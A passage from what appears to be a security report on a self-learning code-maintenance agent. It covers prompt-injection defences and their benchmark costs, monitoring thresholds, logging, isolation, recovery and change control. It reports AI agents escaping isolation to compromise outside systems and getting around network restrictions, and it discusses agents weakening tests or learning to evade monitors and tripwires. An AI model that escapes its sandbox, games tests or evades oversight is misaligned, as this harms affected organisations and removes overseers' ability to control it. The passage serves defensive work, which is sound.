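FIDES, a system Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the agent plan as it goes. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the conversation so far, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can pass the variable to another tool unread, or ask a quarantined model about its contents. The planning model can also open the variable itself, but the whole conversation then takes on the variable's label.

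FIDES can also restrict the form of the quarantined model's answer. A yes-or-no answer about an untrusted email carries at most one bit, which is too little to hold an instruction, so a policy may let the agent act on it. The policy needs to limit how many such answers the agent can act on, because a hundred of them could carry a hundred bits.

FIDES offers a weaker guarantee than the language of Garby and colleagues. It controls direct flows of data, but an observer who sees the order of the agent's tool calls may still infer something about the secret data that influenced them. Costa and colleagues accept this because a stricter rule would forbid nearly every public action once the agent had read anything secret.

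### What the defences cost on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings, with planted instructions meant to divert the agent. The table gives results for FIDES and an ordinary agent, both using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The completion rates are for runs without attacks.

| | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, label checks | FIDES, no checks | FIDES, label checks |
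|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 152 | 0 | 21 | 0 |
| Office tasks completed | 75.0% | 37.0% | 63.5% | 59.0% |
| Travel tasks completed | 70.0% | 73.0% | 50.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking tasks completed | 98.8% | 37.5% | 65.0% | 52.5% |
| Slack tasks completed | 93.3% | 20.0% | 63.8% | 47.6% |

The zeros partly result from the set-up. Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every kind of field that the benchmark's attacks use, whereas a real company has to guess which fields an attacker will reach. They also discounted a few attacks that the benchmark had counted as successes, such as those where the policy had blocked the action.

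Hiding data in variables restores much of the performance lost to the checks in three of the four settings, but FIDES still completes only about half of the banking and Slack tasks. Some of these failures are intended, because several banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent. Others happened because GPT-4o mixed up its variables, and a stronger model, o1, raised the travel score from 41% to 68%.

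For CaMeL, Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, give a completion rate of 67% across AgentDojo. Garby and colleagues reran it on the 16 banking tasks, three times each, and compared it with Randori, an agent written in their own language. These are the results with GPT-5.2:

| | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, checks off | 66.7% | 71.1% | 1 of 240 |
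| CaMeL, checks on | 37.5% | 30% | 0 of 231 |
| Randori, checks on | 75% | 65% | 2 of 432 |

Not all of CaMeL's attacked runs finished, and with so few tasks the gap between Randori and the unchecked CaMeL could be chance. The drop when CaMeL's checks are turned on is large, though, and the checks added very little security in this test because planning before reading had already stopped nearly every attack. *SPA* (2026), another system that plans first, shows the same pattern across the whole benchmark. Turning on flow control stopped the 4 attacks out of 949 that had still succeeded, and cut the completion rate from 53.0% to 29.0%.

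In two-thirds of the banking cases, a fixed plan was enough to stop the attack because it needed a tool that the user's task would never call. The labels still matter in the remaining third, where the plan already includes an action such as a payment and the attacker only has to change a detail. A maintenance agent that submits patches all day is nearly always exposed to this second kind of attack.

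### Successors that lose fewer tasks

Randori does better than the checked CaMeL partly because it writes and debugs its program in a simulated environment with no untrusted data, and runs it on real data only once the program works. An ordinary agent that retries after an error has already read untrusted material, so its second attempt starts with a less trusted label than its first.

*APPA* (2026) guides the agent towards a permitted alternative after a refusal. On a different benchmark, its agents completed between 64.2% and 76.7% of tasks, and none of 720 attacks succeeded. Matched versions with permissive controls completed 90% or more of tasks, but between 30% and 39.5% of attacks succeeded. Strict controls therefore still reduce task completion, but by less than in the first systems.

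Another approach is to check the agent's program before it runs. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, in which the agent writes its actions as code and receives secret data in a sealed container. The agent can apply a function to the contents only if the function has no side effects, so it can compare two secret contracts but can't email either of them. The compiler rejects code that breaks this rule. Garby and colleagues report one successful attack in 1,926 trials of TACIT on AgentDojo, which the benchmark's text matching counted because the agent had quoted a hotel review word for word.

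### Why labels pile up

An ordinary program's code shows which inputs affect which outputs, but a language model mixes everything in its context, and nobody can determine by inspection which parts affected an output. It is therefore safest to assume that every output depends on every input and carries all their labels. Eventually everything has every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything, a problem that *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls label explosion.

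If 2% of the items the maintenance agent reads are untrusted, scattered at random, the chance that its context still has no untrusted items after 50 items is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. After 200 items it is under 2%. Labels spread further when an agent learns, because every task in which it retrieves a labelled note from memory takes on the note's label. After a few months, most of what the agent has learned may be too restricted to use.

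A more precise estimate of influence would help. In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) estimate which inputs a model used by examining its attention, the internal weights that determine how much each position in the text draws on earlier ones. They proved that, to a first approximation, an input can influence the output only through attention. But a model may attend to an input without using it, and an input that gets little attention may still decide the answer. So Sightline learns from labelled examples which attention patterns indicate use, and sets its threshold to keep the rate of missed influences below a chosen figure.

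In tests on an AgentDojo agent with a small open model, Sightline removed 50% of the unnecessary labels. It missed 3.9% of real influences, against a target of 5%, and none of the 34 attack calls got past the policy. This is a useful gain, but the target holds only on average and only if new calls resemble those used to set the threshold. Attackers have a strong incentive to write unusual calls. The company would also have to retest the threshold after retraining, as with the verifier's error rate.

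### Deliberate exceptions and who approves them

Every workable system of labels has exceptions. Declassification releases selected secret information, such as when a maintainer lets the agent quote one line of an invoice in a public reply. Endorsement treats selected untrusted data as trusted for some purpose, such as when a maintainer accepts a patch based on a stranger's report.

A person usually has to approve the exception, so approvals are part of the burden. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier evaluations measured this burden unfairly by comparing a defended agent that worked alone with an undefended one that, in practice, would have stopped to ask a person before every consequential action. Their agent, Prudentia, extends FIDES by telling the model about the labels and policies so that it can plan around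 them. Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data before opening it, so an email containing ten tasks needs one request instead of ten.

The table shows AgentDojo results with the model o3-mini. The last column is the total number of approvals in the tasks each agent completed.

| Agent | Tasks completed with no approval | Approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
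| Asks only when a label check fails | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | about 17 |

With another model, o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, and completed slightly fewer tasks. The comparison assumes that people approve good requests and refuse bad ones. Fewer requests should make that more likely, but each endorsement also covers more. If someone endorses the email without noticing that the seventh of its ten jobs came from an attacker, they approve that job along with the other nine.

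Kolluri and colleagues left out declassification because whether a release is appropriate depends on the recipient and the occasion. Instead, they have people approve each such action.

Randori lets the planning model endorse data before it has read any. With one model, Qwen3.7-plus, removing this ability reduced completed runs from 36 to 30 out of 48. But both successful attacks on Randori relied on an endorsement. The task was to pay a bill as described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file. Without endorsement, the attack fails, but the task also fails when the file is genuine.

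Passing a label check shows only that an action is safe from outside influence and leaks nothing. An agent that has read only trusted internal files can still misunderstand a request or weaken a test.

### When labelled data goes into the weights

A label can follow a note or a file, but it can't follow a training example into a model's weights. Fine-tuning on 300 patches adjusts the same weights repeatedly, so no part of the model can be traced to a single patch. If one patch contained a customer's record, the whole model takes the record's label, in line with SAFE-AI's rule, and so does everything the model writes. Under the Bell–LaPadula rule, that one patch would permanently bar the agent from posting to the public bug tracker. If the company ignores the rule, the record could appear in a reply months later, and no monitor would have the information needed to stop it.

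The simplest remedy is to keep restricted data out of training and in labelled memory, where the monitor can still read its label and the company can delete it. The agent then learns nothing general from that data.

A company that does want to train on it can keep a separate model for each label. A model that never trained on customer records cannot reveal them, unless someone mislabelled a record. But with ten customers whose data must stay apart, there are 1,024 possible combinations of access, and each would need its own model. It is cheaper to train an adapter for each customer, which is a small set of extra weights trained while the main model stays fixed. The company loads only the adapters that the current task may use, so ten adapters cover all the combinations. The output takes the labels of the loaded adapters. The modular architecture that Tiwari and colleagues proposed in 2024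 likewise uses separate parts of a model to control information flow. Adapters trained separately may work less well together than one model trained on everything.

Differential privacy keeps a single model and limits how much any one example can affect it. During training, the company caps each example's effect on the weights and adds random noise. If D and D′ are training sets that differ in one example, then for any set of outcomes S:

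P(training on D gives a result in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a result in S) + δ

Smaller values of ε (epsilon) give stronger protection, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure. Ignoring δ, suppose a model that never saw a customer's password would produce it one time in a million. A model trained on one patch containing the password would produce it at most 2.7 times in a million if ε = 1, and at most about 3,000 times in a million if ε = 8.

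The protection applies to individual examples, but a secret often appears in several. If the password is in ten patches, the exponent is multiplied by ten, and even with ε = 1 the limit rises to about 2%. Reusing old patches every weekend also weakens the protection, because each round of training on the same patch adds to the total ε. The formula also limits how much one planted patch can affect the model, but it gives no useful limit for the 250 poisoned documents in the experiments by Souly and colleagues.

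| Remedy | What it guarantees | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep restricted data in labelled memory | The weights never contain it | The agent can't generalise from it |
| A model for each label | A model reveals nothing from data it never trained on | Many models to train and store |
| An adapter for each label | The same, while the adapter is not loaded | Possibly weaker results when combined |
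| Differential privacy | A numerical limit on the effect of any one example | Less accurate models, and weak protection for repeated secrets |

The first three depend on accurate labels, and a patch's label is often too strict. If the agent read an invoice while fixing a bug, its patch inherits the invoice's label even when the code contains nothing about the customer, so most useful patches could be barred from the general training set unless someone declassifies them. In practice, the maintainer who accepts the patch will do this, and will have to check it for customer data as well as bugs.

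## Isolation, logging, monitoring and recovery

Permission checks and labels will sometimes fail, so the company also needs controls for when they do. Isolation limits what a failure can affect. Logs and monitoring help people notice the failure, and recovery procedures help them repair what they can.

### A separate environment for each run

Isolation means running the agent where it can reach only what its task needs. When the maintenance agent starts on a bug report, the company can create a virtual machine, which is software that behaves like a separate computer, and delete it once the patch is finished. Each run gets its own:

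- Network. The machine can contact the code server and a few others, and a firewall outside the machine blocks everything else.
- Credentials. The passwords and access tokens work only for this run and expire when it ends. If one leaks, the company can cancel it without interrupting other runs.
- Storage. The run starts with a fresh copy of the code and cannot see files from other runs.

Separate storage for each run matters more for a learning agent than for an ordinary program. If every run can write to the same temporary folder, the agent can leave notes there and read them in a later run. The folder then becomes a second memory without the labels and checks that protect the approved one. To prevent this, the company can give each run a read-only copy of the approved memory and move any new notes to quarantine when the run ends.

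NIST includes two controls of this kind, system partitioning (SC-32) and process isolation (SC-39), among the candidates for its predictive AI overlay.

### Shared services belong inside the boundary

Separate runs usually still share some services. To find the real boundary, the company lists everything a run can contact, then everything those services can contact, and continues until the list stops growing. The start of the list might look like this:

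| The run can contact | That service can contact | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Package server | The public internet | It fetches or sends data on the agent's behalf |
| Test database | A backup of customer records | The agent reads real invoices |
| Login service | Every company system | The agent obtains somebody else's access |
| Log collector | The log archive | The agent erases evidence |

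In this example, the agent has a possible route to the internet even if the firewall is working perfectly. The services in the left-hand column are therefore part of the trusted computing base, and the company has to check them as carefully as the firewall. Otherwise it can't be sure that every action goes through the reference monitor.

Removing a large package server is often easier than verifying it. The company could put the few hundred packages its software uses on a disk that is read-only during runs, and update the disk weekly after a review. The agent then couldn't try a new library until somebody had added it. This is inconvenient, but it would also have delayed the stranger's library.

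### What a useful log records

A conventional audit log records who did what. The one that OpenAI provides to organisations on its platform, for example, lists user actions and configuration changes. For a learning agent, the log also has to record the agent's state. Suppose the maintenance agent has weakened a test. A useful entry would contain the time, the run's identity and the following:

| Field | Example | Why investigators need it |
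|---|---|---|
| Model version | Hash of the weights that went live on 9 March | They can test the same model again |
| Memory state | Snapshot 311, with notes 17 and 204 retrieved | A note may have prompted the edit |
| Permissions | May edit code and tests, but not the scoring copy | They can tell a misused permission from a break-in |
| Action | Run the saved script "tidy up" | It is what the agent requested |
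| Effect | Two checks removed from the invoice test | The script's name gives no hint of this |

The monitor should write most of the log entry, and the server that carried out the action should record the action's effect. The agent shouldn't write any of these fields, because it could get them wrong or leave something out. The agent's explanation is still worth keeping in a separate field, as a lead for investigators.

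A log this detailed may include customers' data, and its label will then limit who can read it.

### Append-only logs and signatures

Like the provenance ledger, the log should accept new entries but no edits. A common design for such an append-only log links the entries with hashes. If H is the hash function and hₙ is the code stored with entry n:

hₙ = H(entry n, hₙ₋₁)

Each code depends on every earlier entry, so if somebody alters entry 50, the stored codes from there onwards no longer match. An intruder who controls the log server could recompute them all. To make this detectable, the server regularly signs the latest code and sends it to a separate machine, which keeps it for comparison. If the server does this every ten minutes, an intruder has at most ten minutes to rewrite the newest entries undetected.

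A maintainer's signature on a patch also supports non-repudiation, because it identifies who approved the patch. For the agent's own actions, log entries should establish which version acted and who authorised it. The monitor should hold the key that signs these entries, since a compromised run with the key could sign false ones. Even when every signature is valid, the log can't reveal actions that were never recorded.

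### Who reads the log

The reviewer should be independent of the team that runs the agent, because that team's targets may depend on the number of patches completed. If the agent takes 500 actions a day, a reviewer who spent a minute on each log entry would need more than eight hours to read one day's entries.

Random samples take less time to review but can miss rare events. If the agent weakens one test a day and the reviewer reads 20 random entries, the reviewer has a 4% chance of reading the bad entry each day and about a 56% chance of reading at least one over 20 working days. If the agent edits only ten tests a day, the reviewer could read all ten edits in half the time and see the bad one on the first day.

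Large developers use another model to choose which agent activity people review. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents examines their messages, written reasoning, tool calls and results, and shows people only the suspicious cases, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. The monitor covered more than 99.9% of the traffic. But IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI could not yet confidently measure how often the monitor missed problems in real traffic. Random samples therefore remain useful, because they include cases that the monitor did not flag.

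### Setting a threshold, and the false alarms that follow

Monitoring compares what the agent is doing with a baseline, a record of its normal behaviour. The company might score each action by how unusual it is, based on things like which files the agent accesses. It would then collect the scores from a month in which reviewers found no problems and set a threshold that only one in 1,000 of them exceeds. Any later action that scores above the threshold raises an alert.

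For one maintenance agent, that means a false alarm every two days. A company with 200 such agents would have 100,000 actions a day to monitor. Suppose ten of those are harmful and a reviewer needs ten minutes for each alert. These invented figures show what three different thresholds might do:

| Harmless actions flagged | Harmful actions flagged | False alarms a day | Real alerts a day | Review time a day |
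|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 98% | 1,000 | 9.8 | 168 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 100 | 9 | 18 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 60% | 10 | 6 | 2.7 hours |

At the middle threshold, the share of alerts that are real is:

9 / (9 + 100) = 8%

Reviewers who see 11 false alarms for every real one will probably start to dismiss alerts without much thought. At the strictest threshold, one person can handle the work, but four harmful actions get through every day. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) examines failures that include oversight saturating before people can intervene. Volumes can be far larger than in this example. AINews reported that OpenAI's monitor had reviewed tens of millions of agent runs, and a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 would produce 10,000 false alarms for every 10 million runs.

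Adding a slower, more careful check reduces the number of alerts a person has to review. If it dismisses 90% of the false alarms at the middle threshold and 5% of the real ones, about 19 alerts a day remain, which a person can review in three hours. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers before a person responds, starting with probes of the model's internal activity and ending with an automated investigation. The detectors that need little computing power run on everything, and those that need more run only on what the earlier ones flag. Even so, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) put the overhead at roughly 20% of the computing power used by the monitored models.

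Tripwires produce far fewer false alarms. The company could leave a fake password in a folder that no task requires. Since nobody has a legitimate reason to use the password, any attempt to use it deserves attention. A tripwire detects only the behaviour it was built for, though. The company must also keep it out of the training data so that the agent doesn't learn to avoid it.

### When learning moves the baseline

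Suppose the company also counts test edits. The agent averages four a day, and an alert goes off on any day with ten or more. Random variation would cause about two false alarms in a year of 240 working days. Then maintainers start accepting patches with more thorough tests, and the weekend's training teaches the agent to write them. It now averages eight edits a day, all of them good, and the alert goes off on about 68 days a year.

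This is the drawback of a fixed baseline. An adaptive baseline follows recent behaviour, for example by raising an alert at 2.5 times the average of the previous four weeks. This threshold also starts at ten, but it settles at 20 within about a month of the change, and the false alarms almost stop.

Like a budget recalculated from recent logs, the adaptive baseline can also adjust to harmful change. Suppose the agent is weakening tests, and its edits increase by 10% a week. Each week's average is only about 1.26 times that of the previous four weeks, so the adaptive alert does not go off. After 26 weeks the agent is making about 48 edits a day, 12 times as many as at the start. With the fixed baseline, the agent's daily average would have passed the threshold in the tenth week, and random variation would probably have set off the alert sooner.

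The company can use both thresholds, since the adaptive one is good at detecting sudden changes and the fixed one at detecting slow ones. When the fixed alert keeps going off, somebody should read a sample of the edits before approving a higher baseline. That approval normally comes when the company approves a new model version. The company should keep the old baseline for comparison. Running the old and new models on the same bug reports also helps, because it shows whether the extra edits come from training or just from a busier month.

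Alerts should not be part of the reward signal. If training penalises the agent for setting off alerts, the agent may learn to avoid them without giving up the behaviour that triggers them. Removing flagged patches from the training set is safer but has a similar weakness, because any harmful patches that remain are ones the monitor can't detect.

### Stopping the agent and cancelling its access

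With a fail-safe stop, the agent can act only while it holds a permit that the monitor renews every 30 seconds. If the monitor crashes, the permit expires and the agent stops, whereas an ordinary stop button does nothing if its command fails to arrive. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a fail-safe system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also halts it if the system itself goes down.

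This reduces availability because a fault in the monitor now stops healthy agents too. An abrupt stop can also leave work half finished, such as a database with only some records converted, so the agent should make such changes in steps the company can reverse.

The maintenance agent acts about once a minute in an eight-hour day. If an alert takes 30 minutes to arrive and the person on duty needs another 30 to decide, the agent will take about 60 more actions before it stops.

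The company should then cancel every credential the run could read, whether or not the log shows that the agent used it. Some access tokens keep working until they expire, even after an administrator closes the account. The agent may also have created a scheduled job that runs under a different account. Stopping the agent does not disable such tokens or jobs, so the company has to look for both.

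### Restoring weights and memory

Investigators should copy the weights, memory and disk as evidence before the company restores anything. The company then restores the weights, memory and saved scripts from the same date. If it combines February's weights with April's memory, the notes in that memory may lead the older model to repeat the same behaviour, and nobody will have tested that combination. The list of withdrawn notes still applies to whatever the company restores.

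The backup to restore is one from before the harmful learning began, which may be long before the alert. In the example of the slowly increasing test edits, the fixed alert might not go off until the tenth week. A company that keeps eight weekly copies would have no clean version left by then. It should keep backups for longer than its slowest alert takes to go off, or keep a few old versions permanently.

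### What restoring the model does not undo

Restoring the model changes what the agent will do next but doesn't undo emails it has sent, payments it has made or faulty patches that customers have installed. A password the agent posted on the public bug tracker works until somebody changes it, and other people may have copied the page.

Staff can use the effect field in the log to list everything the agent did outside the company since its last clean version, then replace passwords, issue corrected software and warn the people affected. Some harm can't be undone, such as the leak of a customer's record. This is a strong reason to hold back an action's effects until the checks are complete, if the task allows a delay.

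A company also has authority only over its own systems. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems that several organisations share under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. As agents move from the first kind of system towards the last, other parties hold more of the necessary controls. If another firm's agent has saved bad advice from the maintenance agent in its memory, the company can only ask that firm to delete it.

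### What OpenAI changed after the July 2026 incident

In July 2026, isolation controls failed during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations, and its agents escaped and compromised Hugging Face's systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In its July notice, OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated and encrypted an internal research model and closed it to researchers. It also promised to notify the owners of other services where the models had used exposed credentials.

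In August OpenAI described longer-term changes, most fully in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Some were complete and others were still in progress.

| Control | Change |
|---|---|
| Isolation of code | High-risk code must run inside virtual machines |
| Network | Two independent layers limit which destinations a run can reach |
| Shared services | OpenAI is isolating, restricting, replacing or removing them |
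| Credentials | Fewer accounts have permanent privileges |
| Monitoring | Automated systems read models' written reasoning in all training and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Response | Staff must pause the activity after the most serious alerts unless they can establish a false alarm within 30 minutes |

The changes delayed work at OpenAI, which paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. In mid-August, many research jobs were still waiting to move to the new environments.

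OpenAI also tested the instructions and surrounding software that its products normally use, which the evaluations had left out. In preliminary experiments, adding these reduced models' tendency to compromise systems outside the task to less than 1% of its earlier level. However, this reduction depends on how the model responds to instructions, which further training can change.

A published list of changes shows what OpenAI thinks was missing and gives outsiders something to check, but it doesn't show whether the controls work. OpenAI estimated that its improved monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. However, it had used what it learned from the investigation to make the monitor better at recognising this kind of behaviour, so a replay of the same events is an easy test.

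Someone also has to act on an alert. One OpenAI team had noticed some of the behaviour in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI has since been writing clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, who must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it.

On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around the network restrictions and reached the public internet. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reported that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours. In its safety case, a structured argument that the training was safe enough, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. The company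 then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

In October OpenAI moved this training to an offline environment and had its strongest models attack it. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between isolated tasks. The company strengthened its defences and resumed training. By 18 November it was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

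Finding those faults in a deliberate test is better evidence than a list of new controls, but it doesn't establish how many faults remain. A period without failures would have to be long to be strong evidence. If failures like those in July and September happened at random about once every three months, there would be a 51% chance of two months without a failure even if the changes had achieved nothing. That chance would fall to 5% only over nine months, and by then OpenAI would probably be training different models.

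## Approving changes when the agent is retrained

A company can rarely observe one version of a learning agent for nine months. The maintenance agent has new weights every Monday, so every weekend somebody has to decide whether the next version may replace the current one. Security staff call this change control, which is part of configuration management, the practice of recording what a system consists of and governing how it changes.

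### One weekend's training, from request to release

Suppose the company wants to train the running version, which went live on 9 March, on the week's 300 accepted patches. Three of the controls NIST has tailored for predictive AI cover most of the work of approving that change: CM-02 on baselines, CM-04 on impact analysis and RA-05 on vulnerability scanning.

1. Record the baseline. NIST extends CM-02 to "dynamic models", the software that runs them, and the settings of the data and training pipelines. The company records the hash of the weights, the agent's standing instructions, its tools and permissions, a snapshot of its memory, and the version of every library involved.
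2. Propose the change. On Friday an engineer files a request that lists the patches, the training settings and anything that differs from last week. This time the engineer also wants to upgrade the training library.
3. Analyse the impact. An analyst notices that 45 of the patches edit tests, compared with about 15 in a normal week. The analyst also asks the engineer to postpone the library upgrade, because if the agent's behaviour changes, the company will want to know which of the two changes caused it.
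4. Train and test separately. The training job writes the new model to its holding area, and staff test it on machines with no connection to the live service. They also scan for vulnerabilities. NIST suggests scanning at deployment, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals based on risk.
5. Approve. Somebody other than the engineer compares the results with limits that the company set before training, then signs the hash of the new weights. The release job refuses any other file.
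6. Deploy in stages. The new version handles 5% of the work on Monday, 25% on Tuesday and everything from Thursday.
7. Keep a way back. The old weights and the matching memory stay ready to restore.

The scan in step 4 finds known flaws in libraries and model files, but it can't detect a bad habit. For that, staff give the old and new models the same 200 past bug reports. These invented results show how the decision might go:

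| Measure | Version of 9 March | New version | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs fixed properly | 150 | 156 | At least 145 |
| Patches that weaken a test | 2 | 7 | At most 4 |

The new version fixes more bugs but fails the second limit, so the company doesn't release it. The difference between two and seven could be chance, but the company set the limit in advance so that nobody could argue it away later. Staff review the 45 patches, find a dozen that loosened tests, and retrain the agent without them. The next version weakens three tests, which is within the limit, so the company releases it.

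Releasing in stages is better at limiting damage than at finding faults. The agent takes 500 actions a day, so a new version given 5% of the work on Monday will take 25. If it does something harmful in one action out of 200, there is a 12% chance that it will do so at least once that day. With a full release, the chance would be 92%. The company therefore shouldn't take a Monday without harmful actions as evidence that the version is sound.

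While both versions are running, each needs its own copy of the memory. Otherwise the old version will read notes that the new one wrote, and the company will no longer have an unaffected version to go back to.

### What counts as a change

The company can detect some changes to the agent by hashing its weights each morning, but not all of them.

| Change | Would a hash of the weights reveal it? | What would |
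|---|---|---|
| Weekend fine-tuning | Yes, unless training put the changes in a separate adapter file | A hash of every model file |
| A new note in memory | No | Comparing memory snapshots |
| A new tool or saved script | No | Hashes of the scripts and the tool list |
| New instructions or settings | No | Hashes of those files |
| A silent update by a supplier that hosts the model | No, because the company has no file to hash | Repeating fixed test questions |

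Updates made by the supplier are the hardest to notice. If the company rents its model instead of running it, the supplier can replace the model without changing its name. The company could ask the model the same 100 questions every morning and compare the answers. Because a hosted model's answers vary a little anyway, the company would have to compare how often the model gives each kind of answer overall, and it could easily miss a small update. A contract that fixes the version and requires notice of changes is a better safeguard, if the supplier will agree to one.

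Even when a hash reveals a change, it doesn't show how large the change is. Altering one number in the weights produces a completely different hash, and so does a month of training.

The size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. NIST warns in its discussion of CM-04 that "minor configuration changes could significantly alter model behavior", and mentions bias, drift and loss of accuracy. For the maintenance agent, a minor change might be rewording one sentence in its instructions, or rounding the weights to save memory. If such changes can have large effects, RA-05 is harder to apply, because its suggested wording calls for a new scan after "significant" changes without defining them, and nobody can reliably tell which changes are significant before analysing them.

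Sorting changes by what they could affect is more practical. A change to weights, instructions, tools or permissions can influence every task, so each should go through impact analysis. The agent may also write dozens of notes to its memory a day, too many to approve separately, so the company approves the rules for writing notes and checks that the memory still satisfies them. NIST applies its baseline control, CM-02, only to training and maintenance. That suits a model that stays the same between updates, but an agent with a memory also needs a baseline during deployment.

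### Whether the official has to sign again

A retrained version that change control has approved to go live may still need a new authorisation from the official who accepted the agent's risk. DoD expects that adding a model to an approved system will typically not require a new authorisation. However, the authorising official has the final say and should make a new decision if the system's risk changes. DoD also considers it key to define the conditions for retraining before the system goes into operation.

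Under this approach, one authorisation could cover many weekly versions of the maintenance agent as long as its risk stayed about the same. Somebody has to check for changes in risk and tell the official if, for example, retraining triples the chance that the agent weakens tests, as in the earlier risk calculation. DoD does not make officials responsible for a model's performance, but it wants them to consider performance figures in their decisions. Poor performance and security risk are hard to separate when an agent edits its own tests.

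The department also wants to extend continuous authorisation to AI. To qualify, a system must have, among other things, continuous monitoring and active cyber defence, and its authorisation lasts as long as the owner maintains them. As of July 2025, the department had not yet set specific criteria for AI systems.

Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view by focusing on testing in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*. The researchers, from the department's AI office, MITRE and Johns Hopkins University, describe learning as a kind of drift inside the system. They would make any declaration of assurance depend on the work that maintains it, including retesting at intervals or after particular events. Under this approach, the official's approval would lapse if the company stopped testing its weekly versions, even if nothing had gone wrong.

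### Common Criteria: a certificate for one version

Regulators and certification bodies outside the defence department have faced the same question. The oldest of the three schemes compared here is the Common Criteria, an international standard (ISO/IEC 15408) for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. A laboratory checks a product against a written set of security claims, and a national body certifies it. The certificate covers one version in one configuration.

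The countries that recognise each other's certificates have agreed rules, known as assurance continuity, for handling changes to a certified product. The developer writes an impact analysis report that lists every change and explains what original evidence each one affects. The certification body then decides whether the changes are minor or major. If they are minor, it extends the certificate to the new version and relies on the developer's own testing. If they are major, a laboratory has to evaluate the product again, although it can reuse any evidence that still holds. Extending a certificate gives no assurance against attacks discovered since the original evaluation. The developer needs a separate reassessment for that.

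These rules work when a developer can trace the effects of a change. A firewall's maker, for example, can show that a new menu doesn't affect the code that filters traffic. But after the maintenance agent trains on 300 patches, nobody can show that its handling of passwords is unchanged, because training may adjust any of its weights. A certification body would have good reason to treat every weekend's training as a major change that requires a new evaluation, which usually takes months.

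The company could avoid this by certifying only the reference monitor and leaving the model outside the certified product, so that retraining wouldn't change the product. The certificate would give buyers some confidence that the monitor enforces its policy, but none that the agent writes good patches.

### The FDA's plans: approving a change before it happens

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that reads scans. A device maker must normally file a new submission before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains an optional alternative for AI. The maker includes a plan for future changes in its first application, and if the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again.

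In a webinar on the policy, FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), officials went through the plan's three parts. A plan for the maintenance agent might look like this:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change: "retrain weekly on accepted patches to the billing code, using the same training settings".
- The modification protocol covers how the company manages data, retrains the model, evaluates it and releases the update. It includes the limits that each version must meet, such as weakening at most 4 tests in 200 reports.
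- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

The description also states whether updates are automatic and whether every copy of the device gets the same update. For the maintenance agent, weekend training would be a global change, while notes in one agent's memory would be local and automatic. The policy covers devices that learn continuously, but FDA staff noted that automatic updates add complexity, suggested setting clear boundaries for them, and urged makers to discuss such plans with the FDA early.

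Before using the plan to make a change, the maker checks whether the change is in the plan's description, and whether it followed the agreed methods and met the agreed performance. If either check fails, the change will usually need a new submission. In one of FDA's examples, an imaging system highlights possible cancers during a procedure. Its maker can retrain it to work 20% faster because the plan allows greater speed as long as accuracy stays above a set level. Using the system with a different dose of the imaging drug requires a new submission because that change is not in the plan.

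FDA considers three kinds of change generally suitable: better measured performance, new or additional inputs, and limited changes in use, such as use for a particular group of the patients the device already serves. Weekly training fits the first kind. Reading bug reports from a second tracker might fit the second. Giving the agent permission to write to the customer database, or replacing its underlying model with a supplier's latest one, would fit none of them. FDA authorises a plan for the version of the device it reviewed, so after a significant change outside the plan, the maker has to get the plan authorised again with the modified device.

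The makers of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease, have retrained their product under such a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes the conditions. The updated model had to meet the original's targets for sensitivity and specificity (the shares of sick and healthy patients classified correctly). No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. The team also compared the two versions on subgroups of patients to confirm that the new one did not perform worse for any group.

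### How often device makers use the plans

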